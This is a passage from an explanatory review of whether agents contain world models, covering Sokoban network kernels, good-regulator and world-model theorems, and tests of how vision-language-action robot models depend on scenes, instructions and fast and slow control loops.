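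The kernels therefore store where a box goes when the player pushes it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned transition model, a model of how actions change the state of the world. On this account, long routes should fade on boards much larger than the 10 × 10 ones used in training. To counter this, they multiplied the strength of the kernels by 1.4, and the network solved a 40 × 40 level. This is strong evidence for the account, because a wrong one would have been unlikely to have led to such a specific repair.

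The account is incomplete because the researchers could find no meaning for 21 of the channels. They worked out most of the details in one network, although four separately trained networks had similar kernels.

Whether the network searches depends partly on the definition. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign that the network assigned a value to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search in this sense. Bush and colleagues thought that the growth of routes from both ends strongly resembled a search. The circuit chooses between competing partial routes, but it seems to do so by the strength of their activity rather than by explicitly comparing outcomes. This is enough to count as planning under Bush and colleagues' definition.

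### Must a good regulator be a model?

All the evidence for stored plans came from inside the network. Some theorists have tried to show that any agent that behaves successfully must have a model. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

A regulator, in Conant and Ashby's sense, is meant to make the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose it responds to the same state of a machine sometimes with A and sometimes with B. If A and B lead to different outcomes, the outcome becomes less predictable. A good regulator that is no more complicated than necessary therefore gives one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby regarded this mapping from states to responses as a model of the machine.

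The theorem is weaker than its title. It doesn't cover good regulators that are more complicated than necessary. The mapping may also give the same response to every state, in which case the "model" contains no information about which state the machine is in. For example, a heater that is always on would count as a model if constant heat kept the room's temperature steadiest.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the theorem that covers all good regulators, but they changed the definition of a model to a set of beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute to the agent. Consistency means that whenever the agent acts and receives a new sensor reading, its new "belief" must follow from the old one.

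A simple thermostat shows how this works. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on when the room falls to 19 degrees and off when it rises to 22. In between, it receives no signal and leaves the heater as it is. Starting at 19 degrees with the heater on, the system passes through six combinations:

- heater on, at 19, 20 and 21 degrees
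- heater off, at 22, 21 and 20 degrees.

It then starts again, so the temperature always stays between 19 and 22. An observer can say that the thermostat "believes" the temperature is 19, 20 or 21 when the heater is on, and 20, 21 or 22 when it is off. These beliefs change consistently. If the heater is on and the "hot" signal arrives, the temperature must be 22, which is one of the temperatures the thermostat "believes" possible once the heater is off. The new belief is vaguer than it could be, which the definition permits because an agent may forget.

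Let *x* be the agent's internal state and *y* the state of the environment. Suppose every pair (*x*, *y*) in a set *R* counts as successful, and the system never leaves *R* once it enters. The belief attributed to an agent in state *x* is the set of all *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in *R*. According to the theorem, an agent regulates successfully within *R* if and only if an observer can consistently interpret it as holding these beliefs and always believing that its goal is met.

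Because the theorem works in both directions, saying that an agent holds beliefs in this sense adds nothing to saying that it regulates successfully. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this. They apply the theorem to a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore one unchanging belief, and they don't recommend taking that belief seriously. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, would change in a complicated way with the evidence. The number of internal states an agent has also limits how many different beliefs one can attribute to it in this way. The thermostat has two states, and an observer would find no list of temperatures inside it.

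### Extracting a world model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved something stronger, but only for agents that can do much more than keep one quantity steady. Their *world model* is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
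- The agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions, and faces probabilities that do not change over time.
- The agent accepts goals from outside. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0 is perfect, and one with δ = 0.5 does at least half as well as a perfect one.
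- The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

The proof extracts the model by giving the agent either-or goals and noting its first action. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and an experimenter who doesn't know this figure wants to find it out. The experimenter tells the robot to do one of two things:

- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times
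- press a green button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

The robot can't control how often the door opens, so it should press the button that goes with the more likely result. With *k* = 6, red would succeed 35 per cent of the time and green 65 per cent, so a perfect robot presses green. With *k* = 7, red would succeed 62 per cent of the time, so it presses red. The experimenter raises *k* from 0 to 10, sees the robot switch to red at 7, and estimates the chance of the door opening as 7/10. This estimate doesn't require the robot to say anything about the door or the experimenter to watch it open.

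A less competent robot gives a rougher estimate. If δ is 0.5, it may switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the experimenter's estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. In general, if *p* is the true probability and *p̂* the estimate, then

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

A goal that takes ten pushes has 21 sub-goals, because each push counts as two and pressing the button adds one. The table gives the largest possible error for the door.

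| Sub-goals, *n* | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as a perfect one must reflect the door's behaviour quite accurately if it can manage long enough goals. The exception is rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound at 201 sub-goals is about 0.003, so it may be impossible to tell from the agent's choices whether the event can happen at all.

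Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues also proved that the method cannot work for agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the goal immediately, but not how likely. It makes the same choice between two actions whether their chances of success are 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. They showed that even if the agent always chooses perfectly, its choices put no useful limit on the probability of any particular result.

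The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment, which hardly any animal or robot does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes that restriction, according to its title.

### Why reflex robots are not counterexamples

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one. The robots in the earlier cases are compatible with the theorem, but it doesn't show that they have models.

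A Didabot makes heaps, but it cannot be given a goal, such as putting the cubes in the left-hand corner or making three heaps and then scattering one. The Brussels robots varied the strength of their responses to two kinds of light, which falls far short of a general ability to carry out sequences of instructions. The cricket robot walked to a song but could not be told to visit two singers in a given order. None of these robots meets the theorem's competence condition, so the theorem does not apply to them. Virgo and colleagues' theorem does apply to any of them that keeps itself within some desired range, but the beliefs we can attribute to them on that basis may be as trivial as those of a doorstop.

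The theorem does limit what simple reflexes can do. If a robot built from a few reflexes carried out long, varied instructions nearly as well as possible, its choices would have to reflect the probabilities in its environment. An experimenter could then extract a model of the environment from those choices, even if the designer had not built one in.

The theorem also doesn't cover the Sokoban network, even though the network is very good at a difficult game. Its only goal is to get all the boxes onto targets, and it can't accept a different one, so we can't use the theorem to infer from its success that it has a world model. We know it has part of one because Taufeeque and colleagues found the kernels.

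### Extracted or stored

When Richens and colleagues say that an agent "contains" a world model, they mean that its choices determine one. They state that this does not show how the agent uses the model, or whether it plans with it. It also does not show that any part of the agent stores the model.

Billing's robot with a table of precomputed actions shows the difference. If the table gives the best action for every situation and every goal, the robot meets the theorem's conditions. An experimenter could recover the figure of 0.7 for the door by offering the robot the red and green buttons. But no entry contains that figure, and no part of the robot calculates what the door will do. The information is spread over thousands of entries, each giving only an action.

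Conversely, an agent may store an accurate model but plan so badly with it that its choices reveal little about the model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might find a model in such an agent when their own method could not.

| Agent | Does the theorem guarantee that its choices reveal a model? | Does a part of it store one? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with a complete table of actions for many goals | Yes | No |
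| Robot that plans well with a stored model, for many goals | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that stores a model but plans badly | No | Yes |
| Sokoban network | No, because it has only one goal | Yes, in part |
| Didabot | No | No |

The robots in the first two rows could make identical choices, so no series of either-or goals would distinguish them. The theorem is therefore compatible with Moore's proof that experiments from outside cannot identify an unknown machine. The experimenter learns facts about the environment, and many different machines could make choices that reflect those facts.

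The method also needs much more than ordinary observation. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, and estimating each one with ten attempts takes up to 11 questions, or up to 22,000 in all. An experimenter can put these questions to a computer program and restart it each time, but has no way to give a moth a choice such as whether a flower moves at most six times or more than six times.

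Researchers can use probes to look inside the agent, but they have to decide in advance what to look for, and a powerful enough probe may compute some of the answer itself. Richens and colleagues point out that it can then be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or the two together. For Sokoban, the small probes and the raw-board comparison make it unlikely that the probes computed the plan themselves, and in the later work on kernels, researchers read the plan without any probe.

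The best way to tell whether an agent stores a model would be to change the supposed model. If one part of the robot stores 0.7 for the door, lowering it to 0.2 should change the robot's choices for every goal that involves the door, including goals it has never had before, and the robot should start looking for another way round. In the robot with the table, changing one entry would alter only one choice.

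## Robots driven by vision-language-action models: success read as understanding

Unlike the Sokoban network, a robot driven by a *vision-language-action model* can be given different goals. It receives each goal in writing, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", along with images from its cameras. Several of the best-known models can succeed without doing all three things an observer would naturally infer from seeing the soup in the basket: understanding the sentence, finding the soup and steering towards it.

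### From a sentence to a motor command

Most of these models start as a vision-language model, a large network that has already learned from pictures and text on the internet. Developers then train it on recordings of a robot doing tasks, usually while a person steers it by remote control. In use, it works roughly like this:

1. The software breaks the instruction and the images into small pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers.
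2. The network processes these lists together, so the words can affect how it processes the images.
3. The result becomes commands for the arm and gripper.

Models differ in the third step. As Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, some, such as OpenVLA, reuse a few rare items of vocabulary as codes for movements. Others, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T, have a second network called an *action expert*. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, give the rule for training it. If *x*₁ is the demonstrated action and *x*₀ is random noise, the training program mixes them,

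*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t*·*x*₁,

and the expert learns to predict *x*₁ − *x*₀, the change that leads from the noise to the action. Suppose the demonstrated action is 3 and the noise is −1. A quarter of the way along, the mixture is 0 and the right answer is 4. In use, the expert starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions until it arrives at an action. π0.5 produces a *chunk* of 50 successive actions in this way.

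Both kinds of model learn by imitation and are scored during training only on how well they match the demonstrator's movements. If a scene always comes with the same sentence, a model that uses the sentence scores no better than one that only recognises the scene.

### How LIBERO scores success

Developers usually report results on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. Its four main suites, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write the score as

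*P*(*G*(*sₜ*, *l*) = 1 for some *t* ≤ *H*),

where *sₜ* is the state of the simulated world at time *t*, *l* is the instruction, *H* is the time limit, and *G* is a check that returns 1 if the state satisfies the instruction. The check looks at where the soup is, and nothing about how the robot chose its movements affects the score.

The test tasks also reuse the instructions, objects and backgrounds from training, and change only slightly where the objects start. A model could therefore score well by storing one movement for each task, if it could tell the tasks apart and make small adjustments.

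### Moving the objects, the camera and the arm

Two groups tested this possibility in 2025 by changing the tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives the success rates of three of these models.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera position and angle | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
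| Arm's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Position of the target, or extra objects | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |

Several models performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when Fei and colleagues moved the target. The average for object layout does not show this difference.

Zhou and colleagues found an even sharper drop. When they moved the objects, OpenVLA and π0 failed every time, and π0.5 succeeded at most 38 per cent of the time, on the Goal suite. The arm tended to reach for where the object had been in training. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of soup, the robot picked up the soup, and when they removed the bottle altogether, it closed its gripper on empty air.

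Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised action sequences and layouts. The models can't be replaying movements blindly, because a change of camera would then have no effect, and it cut π0's success from 94.2 to 15.8 per cent. Fei and colleagues also replaced all the images with black frames, and success fell almost to zero. The models therefore use the images, perhaps to recognise the scene, judge how far the movement has progressed, or locate objects by a method that works only from the usual viewpoint.

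### Changing or removing the instruction

Rewording the instruction reduced success less on average than most other changes. The models may understand many ways of saying the same thing, or they may rely on the scene so much that the wording hardly matters. Fei and colleagues tested this by giving OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on the Object suite barely changed. Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction about the salad dressing with "fdsgfdsgsd", and the robot still fetched the dressing.

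However, a blank instruction can hurt performance. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran the same test on more models in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*.

| Success with the instruction, then without it (per cent) | Object suite | Goal suite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 → 96 | 98 → 12 |
| X-VLA | 100 → 60 | 94 → 10 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93 → 70 | 97 → 0 |
| π0.5 | 91 → 32 | 93 → 6 |

In the Object suite, the scene usually identifies the task. In the Goal suite, ten tasks start from much the same scene, so a robot that picked one at random would succeed about 10 per cent of the time, and the four scores without an instruction are close to that. These models therefore use the instruction when the scene doesn't identify the task. Fei and colleagues report a large drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on the Long suite, which is hard to reconcile with its fall from 98 to 12 per cent here. Differences in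 model version or test procedure might explain it.

A robot can use an instruction and still be far from understanding it. Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, and it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. Fei and colleagues changed the instruction from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" in a scene that contained both. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the soup. Kunz's flocking robots similarly went after the children's bright clothes.

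| Result | Explanation it rules out | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The arm reaches for the target's old position | The robot can find the target anywhere within reach | A stored path, or visual guidance that works only near familiar positions |
| The gripper closes on empty air | The robot checks that the target is there before grasping | A stored path chosen from the scene, or one chosen from the sentence |
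| The robot fails when only the camera has moved | It replays a movement without using the images | It uses images to locate objects, to recognise the scene or to follow its own progress |
| A nonsense instruction produces the usual movement | It needs the sentence to choose a task in that scene | It uses the sentence only in ambiguous scenes, or never |
| Success on the Goal suite collapses without the sentence | It never uses the sentence | The sentence works as a label for a trained task, or the robot understands parts of it |

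Each row applies only to the models and scenes in that experiment. The last two rows are compatible because they concern different scenes.

### Scores in 2026

Newer models do much better on the altered tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus after fine-tuning on the official demonstrations, 2.1 points ahead of π0.5, and 98.2 per cent on the original LIBERO. The new model succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time when the starting pose was changed, compared with 6.6 per cent for π0. It still has difficulty with changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the objects.

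Some of the improvement since 2025 may come from training on similar changes. Fei and colleagues had already raised one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 67.9 to about 79.5 per cent by training it on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, but its score with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3. In a retest reported in *RoboSeed* (2026), a model called ABot-M0 scored 96.75 per cent on LIBERO and, without extra training, 80.03 per cent on all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus tasks. Learning from LIBERO's demonstrations therefore does not inevitably make a model sensitive to such changes, although a gap of almost 17 points remains.

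Small differences between published scores mean little unless the tests were the same. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used 1,506 of the LIBERO-Plus tasks and tried each one once. At an 80 per cent success rate, chance alone can shift such a score by about 2 points either way. Averages across different kinds of change can also mislead, so *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reports LIBERO-PRO results separately for altered objects, positions, wording and tasks.

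Even a high score on reworded instructions, such as the 91.2 per cent reported in *ΔWAM*, is weak evidence of understanding. Rewording an instruction doesn't change the correct action, so a model that ignored the instruction could score just as well when the scene alone makes the task obvious. A better test is to keep the scene fixed and name a different target, as Fei and colleagues did with the tomato sauce.

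### Changing neurons while the arm moves

Behavioural tests can't show whether a model represents ideas such as "slow" or "up", or whether they affect its movements. Häon and colleagues looked for them in the network's feed-forward layers, whose output is a sum over neurons,

*f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *fₘwₘ*.

Here *fᵢ* is the activity of neuron *i*, which depends on the input, and *wᵢ* is a fixed list of numbers. Because *wᵢ* has the same form as the model's final output, one can calculate which words it favours. Häon and colleagues grouped neurons that favoured words about speed or height, then held their activity at a chosen level while the model ran.

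In simulation, groups of 10 or 20 "fast" neurons in OpenVLA made the arm move about 28 per cent further on average than groups of "slow" neurons did. The effect varied a lot, and in at least one setting there was practically none.

They also tested a version of π0 on a real arm, after training it on demonstrations that varied in height or speed but weren't labelled for either. Activating "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin lower, and activating "slow" neurons reduced the movement the model commanded when carrying a toy seal. Activating random, "high" or "fast" neurons had little effect. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than activating the neurons.

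The speed test was open loop. At each step, Häon and colleagues recorded the commands the model would have issued with the neurons activated, but the arm carried out only the ordinary commands. The result shows that the neurons affect speed commands, but not that the robot could still finish the task if it carried out the altered commands. The researchers tested only pick-and-place tasks, and they found that the same neurons could have different effects in other models or tasks. Changing a robot's speed also reveals little about how it chooses an object.

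Grant and colleagues tried to answer that question by replacing much more of the activity at once. They recorded a model's activity during task A, then copied it into the model's action expert while the robot faced scene B with instructions for task B. π0.5's movements followed task A in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 such episodes, compared with 52.1 per cent for SmolVLA, a smaller model. Grant and colleagues conclude that the action expert runs motor programs tied to fixed places in the workspace.

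This is weaker evidence of memorised positions than it seems. π0.5's action expert has 18 layers, and Grant and colleagues overwrote the last two, from which the model calculates its commands. Suppose a robot finds a cup by sight. When the cup is 30 centimetres away, the robot's last layers hold something equivalent to "move 30 centimetres". Replaying that activity when the cup is 45 centimetres away will make the arm stop at 30. The replay shows that the last layers hold commands for particular movements, but not how the robot worked them out.

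In a test on a real robot arm, Grant and colleagues moved an object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been when they recorded the controller's activity. When they copied that activity into the controller, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. Without it, the arm went to the object's new position. At least in that robot, the intact controller was using visual input to find the object.

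Grant and colleagues' work on instructions is more informative. A simple probe could identify the type of instruction from the late layers with more than 99 per cent accuracy, even in models whose behaviour hardly depended on the instruction. As with Sokoban, this shows only that the information is present. But when they gave no instruction and edited the activity at the positions where its words would have been, four of five models went back to choosing the right task. Edits for the wrong task did not have this effect. The instruction can therefore influence the choice of task in these models, even if the scene often determines that choice first.

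Wulff and Cangelosi tested how particular words affect the movements predicted by π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered instructions, then restored the original activity one layer at a time to see how the predictions changed. Swapping "left" and "right" had some of the largest effects, while naming an object that was not in the scene had surprisingly little. Because they used recorded images and compared each prediction with the original demonstration, their results show that the word "left" matters, but not that the arm would go right when told to.

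Checking every layer exactly is slow, so the study first used a quicker approximation. Its estimates correlated with the exact results at 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. Someone who used only the approximation could have identified the wrong layers in π0.5.

### One loop or several?

Some of these failures may come less from language than from how the robots are built. In *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, Hoffmann and Patni (2025) argue that robots driven by large models are only "weakly embodied". One of their criteria is Pfeifer's principle of parallel, loosely coupled processes. Animals have many loops that run at different speeds, but the robots Hoffmann and Patni reviewed, mostly from 2022 to 2024, typically have one loop from sensors to motors and therefore one time scale. Parallel calculations on a graphics chip don't change this, because they all serve the same loop.

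This is a fair description of the large models, but it leaves out part of the robot. Hoffmann and Patni mention that a model's output is often just a position for the gripper. Something else has to move the joints to reach that position and hold them there against the weight of the load, usually with a fast feedback loop in each joint.

Newer designs also run the learned part at two speeds. A slow vision-language model interprets the scene and the instruction, and a smaller, faster network moves the arm. According to *UniFS* (2026), the slow part typically runs 1 to 5 times a second and the fast part 20 to 50 times. *When to Ask for Help* (Zhang, 2026) gives published rates for individual systems. Hume's slow part runs 4 times a second and its fast part 90 times. Fast-in-Slow issues commands 21.9 times a second and updates its slow part every fourth step, or about 5.5 times a second.

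The action is *a* = *F*(*s*, *z*), where *s* is the latest sensor reading and *z* is the slow model's most recent output, calculated from an older reading and the instruction. The fast part can respond to new readings while *z* stays the same, much as the cricket's fast steering responds to single pulses while a slower process sets its gain.

Not every model with two parts works this way. In *OpenHelix*, Cui, Ding and colleagues (2025) require the fast part to receive its own up-to-date sensor input, such as camera images, and so exclude π0 and GR00T N1. Even Fast-in-Slow is a borderline case, because its fast part consists of the last few layers of the same network that does the slow reasoning (*Fast-in-Slow*, 2025). Zhang describes the slow part as a periodic update rather than an independent process. Hoffmann and Patni's claim of a single time scale is therefore out of date for some robots,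 but two closely linked networks are still very different from the many loosely coupled processes of an insect.

It is also unclear how much it helps to run a model's two parts at different speeds. Cui and colleagues tested robots on objects that moved during the grasp. A model with a single large network succeeded every time when the object stood still and never when it moved. A small, fast controller on its own succeeded in 46 to 84 per cent of attempts with moving objects. They attribute the large model's failure mainly to its use of six past images, which had changed little in training but a lot when objects moved. They also suggest that running the two parts at different speeds may be unnecessary if the slow part's output isn't useful.

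### What caught the slipping cup?

Suppose a robot controlled by a slow model and a fast network is carrying a cup. The cup slips, and a moment later the robot has a firm hold again. An observer might say that the robot noticed the slip and corrected its grip. The slow model may have detected the slip and changed its output, or the fast network may have responded while the slow model's output stayed the same. Or neither may have responded, and the cup slid until its rim caught on the gripper's soft pads.

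Timing can rule out some of these explanations. At Hume's rates, the slow model produces an output every 250 milliseconds. If it takes all of that time to process an image, its response comes about 250 to 500 milliseconds after the cup slips, depending on how soon after the slip it takes in a new image. A correction that starts within 100 milliseconds must therefore come from the fast network, the joint controllers or the mechanics. A late correction is harder to interpret, because the fast network may also respond late. If it issues a chunk of ten actions at 20 per second and the robot carries them all out before the network uses a new image, the robot runs open loop for half a second.

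Interventions would distinguish the explanations more directly.

| Possible source of the recovery | Test | Expected result if this source is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Slow model | Freeze its output at the value from just before the slip | The cup falls |
| Fast network | Feed it sensor readings from a carry without a slip, while the slow model gets the real ones | The cup falls, or the recovery starts much later |
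| Mechanics of the gripper | Keep the motor commands as they are, but fit hard, smooth pads | The cup falls |

Keeping the same commands with the original pads would be a useful comparison. If the cup still settled, the recovery needed no new command, although the joint controllers might have helped.

These tests have the same weakness as removing a moth's sense of touch, since the remaining loops may compensate. If the robot recovers with the slow output frozen, the slow model was not necessary, but it may still contribute when it is running. An experiment that gives the two networks conflicting images would help to measure that contribution. For example, the slow model could see a cup slipping to the left while the fast network sees it slipping to the right, and the experimenter could record which way the gripper moves. This is much easier than with a moth, because software can send each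 network a different image. But the two contributions may not be additive, since the slow output changes how the fast network responds.

Nobody appears to have run this set of tests on a robot recovering from a slip. Zhang's work on Fast-in-Slow comes closest to the first test. He varied the age of the slow part's output that the fast part received, up to eight fast steps (less than half a second), and found that fresher output brought no benefit. This robot is therefore unlikely to depend on the slow part for very quick corrections. However, Zhang did not make objects slip, and his attempt to compare schedules by task completion rate gave a negative result.

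In another experiment, Zhang used OpenVLA as the fast controller and let a separate slow model rewrite its instructions during the task. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, success was 58 per cent without the slow model and 43 per cent with it. On the Goal suite, adding the slow model reduced success by 42 percentage points. This fits Grant and colleagues' finding that instructions matter most in the Goal suite, since a bad rewrite should do most harm where the robot relies on the instruction. An observer who credits the slow model's reasoning when such a robot succeeds could therefore be wrong, because the fast controller may have succeeded despite the rewritten instructions.

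Grant and colleagues' experiment with the displaced object resembles the second test, although π0.5 may not count as a two-speed robot. When they replaced the action expert's activity with a recording, the arm no longer corrected for the object's new position, and its gripper sometimes closed on nothing. In the third test, Hoffmann and Patni expect the mechanics to contribute little because two-finger grippers have simple bodies. Changing the gripper pads would be an easy way to check this.
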